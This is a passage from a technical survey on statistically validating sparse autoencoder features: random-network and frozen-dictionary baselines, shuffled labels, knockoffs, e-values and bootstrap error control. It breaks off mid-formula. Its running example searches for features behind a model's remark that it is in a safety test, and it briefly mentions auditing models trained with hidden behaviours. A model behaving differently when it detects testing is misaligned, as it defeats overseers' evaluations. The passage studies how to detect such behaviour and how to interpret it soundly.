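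The paper applied this test with 20 random networks. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. In a second task, predicting each word's part of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third task used Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of Pythia kept the trained word embeddings, which are the network's input vectors for each token. These vectors already contained some information about location, and by the final layers the trained network predicted location clearly better than the random versions.

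The sentiment result is weaker than it may look because the test used only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at 0.05 only if it does better than all 20. If even one random network does as well, the p-value rises to 0.095. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p-values of at most 0.0042, which would take at least 239 random networks. The later layers did better than the random average, so a larger test might have found a difference.

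Similar results hold for SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. For the first version, they replaced all weights with noise of the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation.

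For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, and another prompt tested the descriptions with fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but in this model it could not detect whether the structure came from training. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

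Heap and colleagues offer an explanation. Language is sparse, in that any given word or concept appears rarely. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many,

x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few entries of z are still active, so an SAE can recover features that respond to recognisable words even though the layer has learned nothing. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

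Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas features from randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores did not show this difference because "the word Tuesday" is at least as easy to verify as an abstract concept.

### Scores that do separate trained from random networks

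Results from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, are more favourable. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on Pythia 1B and on an untrained version of the same model. Dictionaries from the trained model scored much higher on most tests, including sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few features identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Their description scores were only slightly higher, and the untrained model's dictionaries scored higher on one test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

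Several of these comparisons deserve little weight. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same model, and that TPP in particular may mislead across models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on TPP and spurious correlation removal (SCR) can fall as an SAE trains, and advises against using either test. Excluding both removes one result in favor of the trained model, which did clearly better on SCR, and one result against it, on TPP.

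Sparse probing is more reliable, but part of its advantage comes from the network rather than the dictionary. A probe on the model's raw activations was 94% accurate for the trained Pythia and 84% for the untrained one, so there is less for any dictionary to find in the untrained model. This gap is still a real difference between the networks, and it shows that a suitable test can detect what training added.

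Gerasimov and colleagues found the sharpest separation between trained and random networks, using reappearance rates. Almost no features were stable when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the gap between the two networks held over a wide range of matching thresholds. However, SAEs trained on the random network could get high description scores.

This result is somewhat surprising if features of a random network respond to individual words, since every run could find the same words. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had 16,384 features, so perhaps each run covers a different selection or grouping of tokens. Neither paper tests this explanation. Reappearance and description scores measure different things, and a team that reports only description scores has not ruled out that a random network would score as well.

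### Dictionaries with random parts

A random network tests what the model learned. To test what the SAE learned, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and prevented part of the SAE from learning. They did this alongside a test on artificial data with known features. Their three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, in which every feature keeps the random direction it started with
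- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point
- a frozen encoder, in which the random directions that determine when a feature is active stay fixed, while the activation threshold and the decoder can still learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, 160 of them active per token. Description accuracy comes from one run, and the other columns are averages over three seeds.

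| Dictionary | Explained variance | Description accuracy | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test, RAVEL, takes feature activations from one word and inserts them at another. For example, an edit is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

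Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary, the baselines score 0.79 on explained variance (against 0.85 for trained SAEs), 0.87 on descriptions (against 0.90), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). But the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Choosing the best baseline separately for each metric introduces a small winner's curse that inflates the baseline scores.

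Their significance tests also show more differences than "match" implies. Across three model layers, two SAE types and five frozen variants, they made 30 comparisons per metric. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. In one of the 30, the frozen SAE explained no variance and probed at exactly chance level, so its training evidently failed. At layer 19 of Gemma, the best frozen JumpReLU SAE reached a probing accuracy of 0.736, nearly 8 points below the fully trained one.

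Three seeds are also too few to establish a tie. In the probing column, the trained SAE scores 0.721 and the frozen decoder 0.692, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.026 and 0.014. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the frozen decoder to 8 points in favour of the trained SAE.

Chanin rescored one unchanged SAE with different random seeds, which gives a rough threshold for comparing single runs: two scores have to differ by 0.016 in description accuracy, or 0.035 in one-feature probing, before the gap is reliable. The description gap of 0.02 is just above that threshold. However, Chanin's figure comes from a standard setup that scores 1,000 features, and Korznikov and colleagues scored 200, which probably makes their averages noisier. The experiments that varied the number of active features also used a single seed, so small gaps there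 are weak evidence of a real difference.

### How random the baselines are

The baselines differ in how much they can learn, which matters for each metric. Probing and description scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder was still trained in both frozen-decoder baselines, so the frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer null for these two metrics. It did worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.638, significantly below 0.721, and only about 30% of its features had a description accuracy above 0.7.

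The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting points. That rules out a close match but not a partial one. Suppose w is a feature's random starting direction and y a true direction perpendicular to it. The feature can move to

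0.8w + 0.6y

which has length 1, keeps a cosine of 0.8 with w and has a cosine of 0.6 with y. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far beyond anything chance would produce.

Raising the required cosine to 0.95 lowers the largest possible cosine with y to √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. Performance remained surprisingly good, but the SAE could still learn something about the true directions, unlike the fully frozen decoder, whose editing score was 0.554.

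An editing score near 0.5 can mean that the edit did nothing. Such an edit gets about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for leaving the others alone, which average to 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and all frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The trained SAEs could barely edit the model there, so the near-tie is weak evidence about whether their features are meaningful.

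Still, the frozen encoder, which has 73,728 random activation patterns, identifies concepts with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute much of this accuracy to the encoder's size, since with so many patterns, some will correlate with any given concept. The probe picks the best one, as a feature search does.

### What a tie with a random baseline means

Suppose 85% of features from a trained network pass a description test, and so do 80% of features from a random one. If a feature passes, the odds that it reflects something the network learned then rise by a factor of 1.06 (85/80). A developer who reported only the 85% would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

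These results do not show that the trained network's features are meaningless. Two groups can score the same on a test because it measures something they share, even if they differ in everything else. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what a trained network has learned, and Korznikov and colleagues also direct their criticism at the evaluations. A weak metric would give even good and bad dictionaries the same score. Chanin found that most SAEBench scores could not reliably rank four variants of one SAE type. On several of the tests, a different variant scored best with each of three training seeds.

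Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE train the three frozen baselines on the same data, compare the new SAE with them on every metric used to support the claim, and interpret each gap separately. For a single nominated feature, these comparisons only give the typical score of a random dictionary's features, so the developers still have to test whether the feature does better than the alternatives in its own dictionary.

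### Shuffled labels

Before suppressing anything, the developers in the invented search might rank all features by how much more active they are on safety tests than on ordinary prompts. To see what ranking would arise by chance, they can shuffle the labels "safety test" and "ordinary" among the prompts and recalculate every score. This breaks any link between the features and the labels but leaves the activations and the correlations between features unchanged. It takes little computation because the activations are already saved.

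This only works if the prompts are independent. Suppose the developers have ten templates, five for safety tests and five for ordinary prompts, and write ten versions of each. Versions of the same template resemble each other, so the developers have to shuffle the labels by template rather than by prompt. There are 252 ways to assign five labels of each kind to ten templates, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, however many versions they write.

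Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the feature carries some information about the label. Probes on a BERT with random weights can also pass such a test, because the two kinds of review contain different words. Shuffled labels protect against chance findings like those in the salmon study, while comparing with random networks helps avoid crediting training with structure that was already in the text.

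### Random features from the same dictionary

The developers can test whether suppressing a nominated feature has an unusual effect by drawing m other features at random, suppressing each one on the same prompts, and counting how many (b) remove the remark at least as often as the nominated feature does. The p-value is again (1 + b)/(1 + m), because an ordinary feature would be equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 features. Anthropic's comparison of chosen and random features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same idea.

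With 20 random features, the p-value cannot go below 0.048 even if the nominated feature removes the remark every time and the others never do. The number of draws limits how strict the test can be:

| Random features drawn | Smallest possible p-value | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | one feature at the 0.05 level |
| 20 | 0.048 | one feature at the 0.05 level |
| 99 | 0.01 | one feature at the 0.01 level |
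| 239 | 0.0042 | twelve features, with a Bonferroni correction |
| 39,999 | 0.000025 | 2,000 features, with a Bonferroni correction |

The last row is out of reach, because the invented dictionary contains only 32,768 features.

The developers should compare the nominated feature with the individual random features, not just their average. In the invented search, the measured scores of irrelevant features have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the average of 20 such scores has a standard error of only 0.9 points. A feature 3 points above this average would look significantly different from it, although more than a fifth of irrelevant features score that high.

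Random draws can also include relevant features. If all twelve nominated features are real, about 0.6% of the dictionary is relevant, and 239 draws have a 76% chance of including at least one relevant feature. If that feature has as strong an effect as the nominated one, the p-value rises to 2/240, or 0.0083, and the nominated feature fails the corrected test. A failure may mean that several features share the effect, so the developers should check which random features had strong effects before they discard the nominated one.

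### Comparing a winner with other winners

The formula's derivation requires an irrelevant feature to be equally likely to have any rank. A feature selected by a search for its high score does not meet this condition. If none of the 2,000 candidates is relevant, the highest-scoring one still scores about 34% by chance, while a new random feature scores about 20%.

Suppose the developers compare that winning score with the scores of 20 newly drawn features. All 2,020 features are equally irrelevant, so the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them. The chance that it belongs to one of the original 2,000 is

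2,000 / 2,020 = 0.99

An irrelevant winner will therefore beat all 20 random features 99% of the time and get a p-value of 0.048. This gives the test a false positive rate of 99%, when it should be about 5%.

Each null search has to score as many candidates as the real search did, so the developers score 2,000 null candidates and record only the best score. They repeat this m times and let b be the number of null searches whose best score is at least as high as the real winner's. The formula is then valid again, because an irrelevant winner is just one of m + 1 winners chosen the same way.

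Other features from the same dictionary are a poor source of null candidates. The 30,768 untried features provide only 15 separate sets of 2,000, so the p-value could not go below 1/16, or 0.06, and testing them would take 3 million runs of the model. Some of these sets would probably contain relevant features too. A network with random weights does not help either, because it produces gibberish and never makes the remark. For a ranking based on recorded activity, the developers can get null candidates by shuffling the labels. Each shuffle gives new scores for all 2,000 features, and the developers keep the highest.

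To test suppression, researchers can use a sham intervention that changes nothing. They run the unaltered model, say, 50 times on each of the 100 prompts, or 5,000 runs in total, to estimate how often the remark disappears by itself on each prompt. They can then simulate 2,000 sham features from these rates, pick the best, and repeat this thousands of times. In the invented search, the best sham feature would have an average suppression rate of 34% across these repetitions. The best real feature would need about 38 or 39% to pass at the 0.05 level, which is similar to the threshold from the Bonferroni correction.

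A sham shows the effect of noise alone, but it leaves out the small disturbance that suppressing any feature causes. To include that disturbance, the developers can compare the features with single random features in a held-out retest, where this comparison is fair again. They can use the same 239 random features for all twelve features. With 100 new prompts, the test takes (12 + 239) × 100 = 25,100 runs, compared with 200,000 for one null search over 2,000 real features.

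### Matching on frequency and size

Even in a retest, irrelevant features may differ in how much they disturb the model. Suppressing feature i removes fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activations, a change whose size is fᵢ(x) times the length of dᵢ, or zero on tokens where the feature is inactive. In a 500-token answer, suppressing a feature that is active on 5% of tokens changes the activations at 25 tokens on average, while suppressing one that is active on 0.1% usually changes them at one token or none.

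A search that rewards any effect on the answer tends to nominate frequent features with large activations, including some that merely garble the text. Most random features are rarer and weaker, so the nominated ones would do better in the comparison because of their frequency and strength. To remove this advantage, the developers measure how often each nominated feature is active and how large its contribution is when active, then draw random features only from those with similar values, for instance within 20% on both measures.

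The developers have to take these measurements on the prompts used in the experiment. A feature that represents safety tests might be active on 0.01% of ordinary web text but on 5% of tokens in the test prompts. If the developers matched controls to it using web text, most of the controls would never be active during the experiment, and suppressing them would do nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues matched the groups more coarsely, masking four unstable features for every stable one to roughly equalize total activation. Matching by frequency alone would have required a ratio of 2.4, but unstable features also tend to have fewer large activations. Masking the unstable group therefore removed about 1.6 times as many activations yet did less damage, which makes the result more convincing. In a second version, they rescaled the altered reconstruction to its original length, so that the comparison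 did not depend on how much each group contributed to overall size.

With matching, the developers test a more specific hypothesis, that the nominated feature has more effect than other features that are equally active and equally large. The knockoff method goes further by using a synthetic decoy for each feature. But each added matching condition leaves fewer features in the dictionary to use as controls. If only 50 features match a nominated one, its p-value cannot go below 1/51, or about 0.02. That is too high for a Bonferroni correction over twelve features, so the developers would have to accept looser matches or nominate fewer features.

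## Procedures that limit false discoveries among dictionary features

When a dictionary contains too few close matches to serve as controls, researchers can generate artificial controls, as in the knockoff method. Other procedures ablate a feature, removing its contribution while the model runs, or compare how often features are active in two groups of texts. Researchers have tried all three on SAE features. Each tests a different null hypothesis, so a feature can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

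| Procedure | Null hypothesis for one feature | Error that the procedure limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs | Given the other features, its activation adds no information about the label | Expected share of false discoveries |
| Ablation with e-values | Removing it does not change the model's output in the predicted direction | Expected share of false discoveries |
| Bootstrap across all features | It is equally common in both groups of texts | Probability of k or more false discoveries |

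### Knockoffs

Suppose the developers record 512 features on several thousand prompts and label each prompt as a safety test or an ordinary request. The knockoff procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature Xⱼ, generate a column of artificial activations X̃ⱼ (its knockoff) without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff has to leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 columns unchanged.
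2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, and compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, the feature's coefficient minus its knockoff's, ignoring signs.
3. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) is at most q.
4. Report every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t.

*Derandomized knockoffs* (Ren and Barber, 2022) defines the null hypothesis as feature j giving no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. If this is true, the feature and its knockoff are statistically interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with Wⱼ at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have Wⱼ at or above t. With 5 features at or below −t and 60 at or above t, the ratio is (5 + 1)/60 = 0.1, and the developers can report all 60 at q = 0.1.

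The added 1 gives this version its name, knockoff+, and sets a minimum number of features that the procedure must select if it reports any. Even if no feature falls below −t, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of selected features, so the minimum is 10 features at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05. At q = 0.05, the procedure could not report only the developers' twelve nominated features, however strong their effects.

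### A knockoff test of 512 features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia 70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Estimating how features vary together requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of them.

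Under the threshold rule, at most 11 features could be as far below zero as those 129 were above it. If the knockoffs are valid, this imbalance is good evidence that many of the features carry information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution that matched the features' means and covariances. He acknowledges this approximation in the abstract, but claims a guarantee "regardless of the underlying distribution" in the list of contributions. SAE activations are far from normal, since they are never negative and often exactly zero. The third-ranked feature was active on only 5% of sentences, whereas a normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping these two columns therefore changes the joint distribution, which the theorem requires to stay the same, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

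The approximation may still do little harm. Ren and Barber used a similar one on binary data about virus mutations, and they note that in practice it often affects power but not the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar's experiment does not test whether this is also true of SAE activations.

The activity filter did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test. But because of the filter, the paper's estimate that 25% of features are informative applies only to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. Filtering by activity might also exclude features that matter on only a few prompts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had a related problem when it ranked features by how often they fired. The ranking picked features that were always on, and the top token for every one of them was "the".

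The paper's supporting figures are weak. A classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but Enkhbayar measured this on the same sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar writes in the text that the classifier used all 1,024 columns, but in a figure caption that it used only the selected features. This matters because a model with more columns can fit more noise. Ordinary least squares fitted to 4,096 random labels would get about 72% of them right with 1,024 columns of pure noise, and about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's classifier penalised large coefficients, which reduces this overfitting by an unknown amount.

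Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features were clearly separated from the rest. Their average W was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rejected features, and Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by a typical standard deviation, was 1.79. But sorting any list and then cutting it will produce a gap. If we draw values from a normal distribution and select the top quarter, the ratio is about 2.0 and Cohen's d is about 2.7.

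The paper describes the 383 features that the procedure didn't select as noise or spurious correlations, but failing to be selected doesn't establish this. The test may have lacked the power to detect them. An informative feature can also satisfy the null hypothesis. If two features respond to insults in almost the same way, neither adds much once the other is in the model, and the procedure may select neither. The paper also calls the features with the most negative W "misleading", but irrelevant features get a negative W half the time, and the procedure relies on this.

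Passing the test does not show that the model uses a feature, because the labels describe only the sentences, not what Pythia did with them. Guo and colleagues prove that even the sign of an intervention's effect generally cannot be determined from natural activations alone, because interventions can move activations in directions in which natural prompts never move them. In their experiments, predictions from a regression on natural activity had the right sign for only 17–35% of ablations with a nonzero effect, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

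Finally, knockoffs are generated randomly, and Enkhbayar used a single seed. Another seed would have produced different knockoffs and perhaps a different list of features. The false discovery guarantee applies to each run separately and does not ensure that they select the same features. An earlier remedy, much like stability selection, kept the features that most runs selected. It bounded the expected number of false discoveries but not their share. Ren and Barber bounded the share by averaging e-values, a different measure of evidence, across runs.

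### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Its chance of reaching 1/α is then at most α, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) illustrates this with financial traders. If a trader has no skill, one dollar invested with them becomes at most one dollar on average. A trader who turns one dollar into 20 therefore has an e-value of 20 against the hypothesis of no skill. The e-value is valid even if the trader changes strategy every month and copies other traders, which would make a valid p-value hard to calculate.

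The developers can bet on a feature in the same way. They start with one unit of capital and run the model twice on each prompt, once with the feature suppressed and once with the sham intervention. Each time, they stake half their capital on the prediction that only the suppression will remove the remark about being in a test. If they are right, their capital grows by half. If only the sham removes the remark, they lose the stake, and in all other cases the capital stays the same. For an irrelevant feature, wins and losses are equally likely, so the capital does not grow on average. Eight wins without a loss give 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the feature is irrelevant at the 0.05 level.

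Their capital over time is an e-process. If the feature is irrelevant, their expected capital when they stop is at most 1, whatever stopping rule they use. They can therefore check the result after every prompt, which in an ordinary test would raise the false-alarm rate. Asiaee uses the same idea to build confidence sequences, placing a separate series of bets against every possible value of the true average. The interval contains the values for which the capital has not yet reached 1/δ.

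This flexibility reduces statistical power. A standard sign test on the same eight wins gives a p-value of 1/256, or 0.004, while the e-value is only as strong as a p-value of 1/25.6, or 0.039. Wang and Ramdas also say that p-values often give more powerful tests when their assumptions hold.

The size of the stake also affects how many prompts are needed. Suppose the sham removes the remark 20% of the time. If suppressing a feature removes it 60% of the time, betting half the capital on each prompt brings the capital to 20 after roughly 22 prompts. If suppression removes it only 30% of the time, betting half hardly increases the capital at all, and betting about a quarter takes roughly 225 prompts to reach 20.

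### Combining e-values for many features

For many features, Wang and Ramdas propose a counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, called e-BH. With K features and a target rate α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (αk)

The e-BH procedure then reports the k features with the largest e-values, where k is the largest rank at which the e-value reaches its threshold. For example, suppose five features have e-values of 40, 30, 18, 6 and 0.5, and α = 0.1. The thresholds are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and 10. Only the second and third e-values reach their thresholds, so k is 3. e-BH therefore reports the first three features, including the first, even though its e-value is below its threshold.

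If e-BH reports R features, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. Each irrelevant feature on the list therefore adds 1/R, which is at most αe/K, to the share of false discoveries. The e-values of all irrelevant features have an expected sum of at most K, so the expected share of false discoveries is at most α.

This argument holds however the e-values depend on one another, so e-BH suits SAE features well. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires either independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence among them. The standard correction for arbitrary dependence would make the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds about eight times stricter for 2,000 features.

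The developers can also stop whenever they like. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the false discovery rate when they apply it to each feature's capital at the time they stop. This guarantee can fail if they use the highest capital each feature reached, because the expected value of that maximum can exceed 1 even for an irrelevant feature.

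### Averaging many knockoff runs

Ren and Barber showed that the knockoff procedure is a form of e-BH. In a run with p features, each selected feature gets the value

p / (1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t)

and every other feature gets zero. These are not strict e-values, since a single irrelevant feature's expected value can exceed 1. But the expected values of all irrelevant features add up to at most p, and the proof above needs only this sum. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls such numbers relaxed e-values.

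To derandomise the procedure, researchers generate many sets of knockoffs for the same data, compute each feature's e-value for every set, average each feature's e-values and apply e-BH to the averages. These averages are still valid e-values, however strongly the runs depend on one another.

In Enkhbayar's run, each of the 129 selected features would get a value of at least 512/12 = 42.7. To report 129 features at α = 0.1, e-BH requires each to have a value of at least 512/(0.1 × 129) = 39.7, so they pass narrowly. If 100 runs gave similar values but each of these features was selected in only 90 of them, the averages would fall to 38.4, and e-BH might report nothing. Ren and Barber therefore recommend running each knockoff procedure at half the target rate, which gives the selected features higher values, so they can still pass when some runs don't select them.

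They tested the method on 1,840 samples of HIV, looking for mutations linked to resistance to the drug lopinavir among 219 candidates, and repeated the analysis 50 times. With ordinary knockoffs, many mutations appeared in some repeats and not in others. When they averaged over 100 sets of knockoffs, almost every mutation appeared nearly always or nearly never. The averaged method reported fewer mutations, but a comparison with a database of known resistance mutations suggested that a smaller share of them were false. In simulations, the averaged method had similar power to ordinary knockoffs when effects were strong and less power when they were weak.

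Averaging e-values across runs would fix the problem of Enkhbayar's single seed, but not an invalid normal approximation, which would affect every run. It also wouldn't remove the minimum list length. No e-value can exceed p, so any list e-BH reports from knockoffs must contain at least 1/α features, or 20 at α = 0.05.

### Betting on ablations in GPT-2

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026, workshop poster) used e-values to test whether features are causally necessary for a behaviour. It built an e-process for each feature from paired ablations and combined the results with e-BH. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05 and recovered features in proportion to their effect sizes.

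Khera then tested 89 candidate features on the recipient-naming task (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The procedure found six features at α = 0.05, while knockoffs based on a normal distribution found none on the same data. Five of the six had published descriptions that fit the task. This is modest additional support, since candidates for such a task may often have fitting descriptions whether or not ablating them has an effect.

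With 89 candidates, e-BH requires e-values of at least 89/(0.05 × 6) ≈ 297 to report the six features, or 1,780 to report only one. A feature reaches these thresholds after 15 and 19 straight wins, respectively, if each bet stakes half the capital. Unlike knockoffs, e-BH can report a single feature if the evidence is strong enough.

Knockoffs selected no features, but this is less informative than it looks, because at this level they must select at least 20 features or none. Suppose that only the six features are relevant and that knockoffs ranked them above all the others. The procedure would still select nothing unless the next 14 features, all irrelevant, had a positive W, which has about a 1 in 16,000 chance. We should therefore expect no selections even from a perfect ranking, although a poor normal approximation may also have contributed. A comparison at α = 0.2 would be fairer, because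 six selected features with none on the negative side give a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17.

The two methods also test different hypotheses. If a feature carries unique information about the right answer but GPT-2 never uses that information, the feature should pass the knockoff test and fail the ablation test.

Ablating one feature at a time can also miss features whose effects are redundant. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied a feature in GPT-2 small that responded to cryptographic keys and predicted failure on tasks involving them. Removing it at every position in 45 prompts about keys did not change the outcome. The feature may only have accompanied the failures, or several features may have contributed to them and the others compensated for its loss. In the second case, a test of necessity would reject each of those features, even though removing all of them together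 might change the behaviour.

### Allowing a few false discoveries

Carlson's resampling method, mentioned earlier, limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 1 this is the ordinary family-wise error rate. With k = 5 it tolerates up to four false discoveries. In its simplest form, the procedure compares two groups of texts as follows:

1. For each feature, calculate how much more often it is active in one group than in the other, divided by the standard error.
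2. Simulate noise by multiplying each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all features of that text. This preserves the correlations between features.
3. Record the k-th largest simulated statistic, ignoring signs, and repeat many times.
4. Report the features whose real statistics exceed the 95th percentile of these recorded values.

Carlson applied this to an experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some had seen a version of that person's post that used an article as "social cover" for joining. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 12,005 features were active in at least one answer. With k = 1, the procedure found two features that differed between the groups, and with k = 5 it found eleven.

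Preserving the correlations allowed more features to pass. The bootstrap threshold was at most 3.89, the value for the weakest of the eleven features. A version of the Bonferroni correction for k = 5 would require a statistic of about 4.26, which only three of them reach.

The guarantee for these eleven features is fairly weak, however, because four of them (36%) could be false without exceeding the limit. The guarantee also holds only approximately, for large samples and small k. The theory requires k⁸ × (ln pn)⁵ / n to approach zero, where n is the number of texts and p is the number of features. For this experiment the expression is about 1,100 even with k = 1. Bounds of this kind can be very loose, so the approximation may still be good, but the theory does not establish this for 1,033 texts.

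The eleven features also overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as separate findings. Seven of their descriptions mention an article, which is unsurprising because one group had read about an article used as cover. Any feature that tends to accompany a real difference will also differ between the groups, so the null hypothesis is false for all such features. Knockoffs would instead test whether each feature adds information beyond the others. Mencattini et al. (2026), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, describe such entangled effects as a second obstacle alongside multiple testing. They propose a search that recursively divides the data into strata, and apply it to a trial in experimental ecology.

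Carlson's second example shows why the choice of null hypothesis matters. It covers 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation and tests, for each of 3,915 features, the null hypothesis that the feature has zero probability of being active. The procedure reports 818 discoveries with k = 5. But every tested feature had been active in at least one answer, which already disproves its null hypothesis. False discoveries were therefore impossible, so the error guarantee is uninformative. The confidence intervals are more useful. For example, a feature described as "excess money supply" is active in an estimated 21–35% of answers in the population.

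Carlson's guarantee applies to one dictionary, which is the main reason for the advice to choose it in advance. If a researcher tries five dictionaries at the 5% level, the chance that at least one produces k or more false discoveries can be as high as 25%. Such a search is easy because public collections offer SAEs for many layers of the same model. The advice also covers the language model, the method for describing features and any filters. Carlson did not preregister the analysis for the police experiment. In the inflation example, Carlson also removed features with above-median activity in the SAE's training data, but says this choice should ideally be preregistered.

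### Descriptions, other dictionaries and new inputs

These procedures test numbered features, not the descriptions attached to them. The two features that Carlson found with k = 1 had published descriptions about references to articles and news reports. When another language model described the features from the survey answers, it described one of the two as "articles linking police defunding to increased violent crime". The statistical result was the same under both descriptions, but a reader would draw a more specific conclusion from the second. A false discovery rate of 5% does not measure how often wrong descriptions will mislead readers.

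The guarantees also don't cover other seeds of the SAE. To account for them, the developers could train five dictionaries, match a feature across them by its direction, and run the ablation bets on each match. If they average the five e-values, a large result shows only that at least one of the matched features has an effect. To claim that all five do, they have to use the smallest e-value. This is valid because, if any of the five features has no effect, the smallest e-value cannot exceed that feature's own.

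Finally, each result applies only to the inputs and interventions that the researcher sampled. Asiaee asks researchers to declare both before they start, because changing either one changes the claim. In one type of test, the researcher replaces each internal variable with probability p, using its value from another input. The score measures how well an explanation holds up under mild changes at p = 0.1 and under severe ones at p = 0.5.

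Asiaee's method still allows researchers to concentrate on likely failures. They can draw half of the interventions from the declared distribution and half from a set where failures have already appeared, then give the over-sampled interventions less weight. The estimate then applies to the declared distribution, and no result gets more than twice its normal weight. However, the prompts still have to come from the declared population. If researchers test a feature only on chat prompts, they need a new sample to learn whether it has the same effect when the model works as a coding agent.

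## Tests where the right answer is known, and what an empty search shows

The procedures in the last section limit how many false discoveries to expect, but they do not show which discoveries are false or limit how many relevant features a search misses. Counting the false discoveries or the missed features requires knowing which features are relevant. If the developers knew that 20 features in their dictionary were relevant, and 9 of their 12 nominated features were among them, the share of false discoveries would be 3/12 (25%) and recall would be 9/20 (45%).

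Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so researchers create cases where they set the answer themselves. They generate artificial activations from known features, or train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether an auditor finds it.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the comparison with frozen dictionaries, generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of a few of them:

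x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

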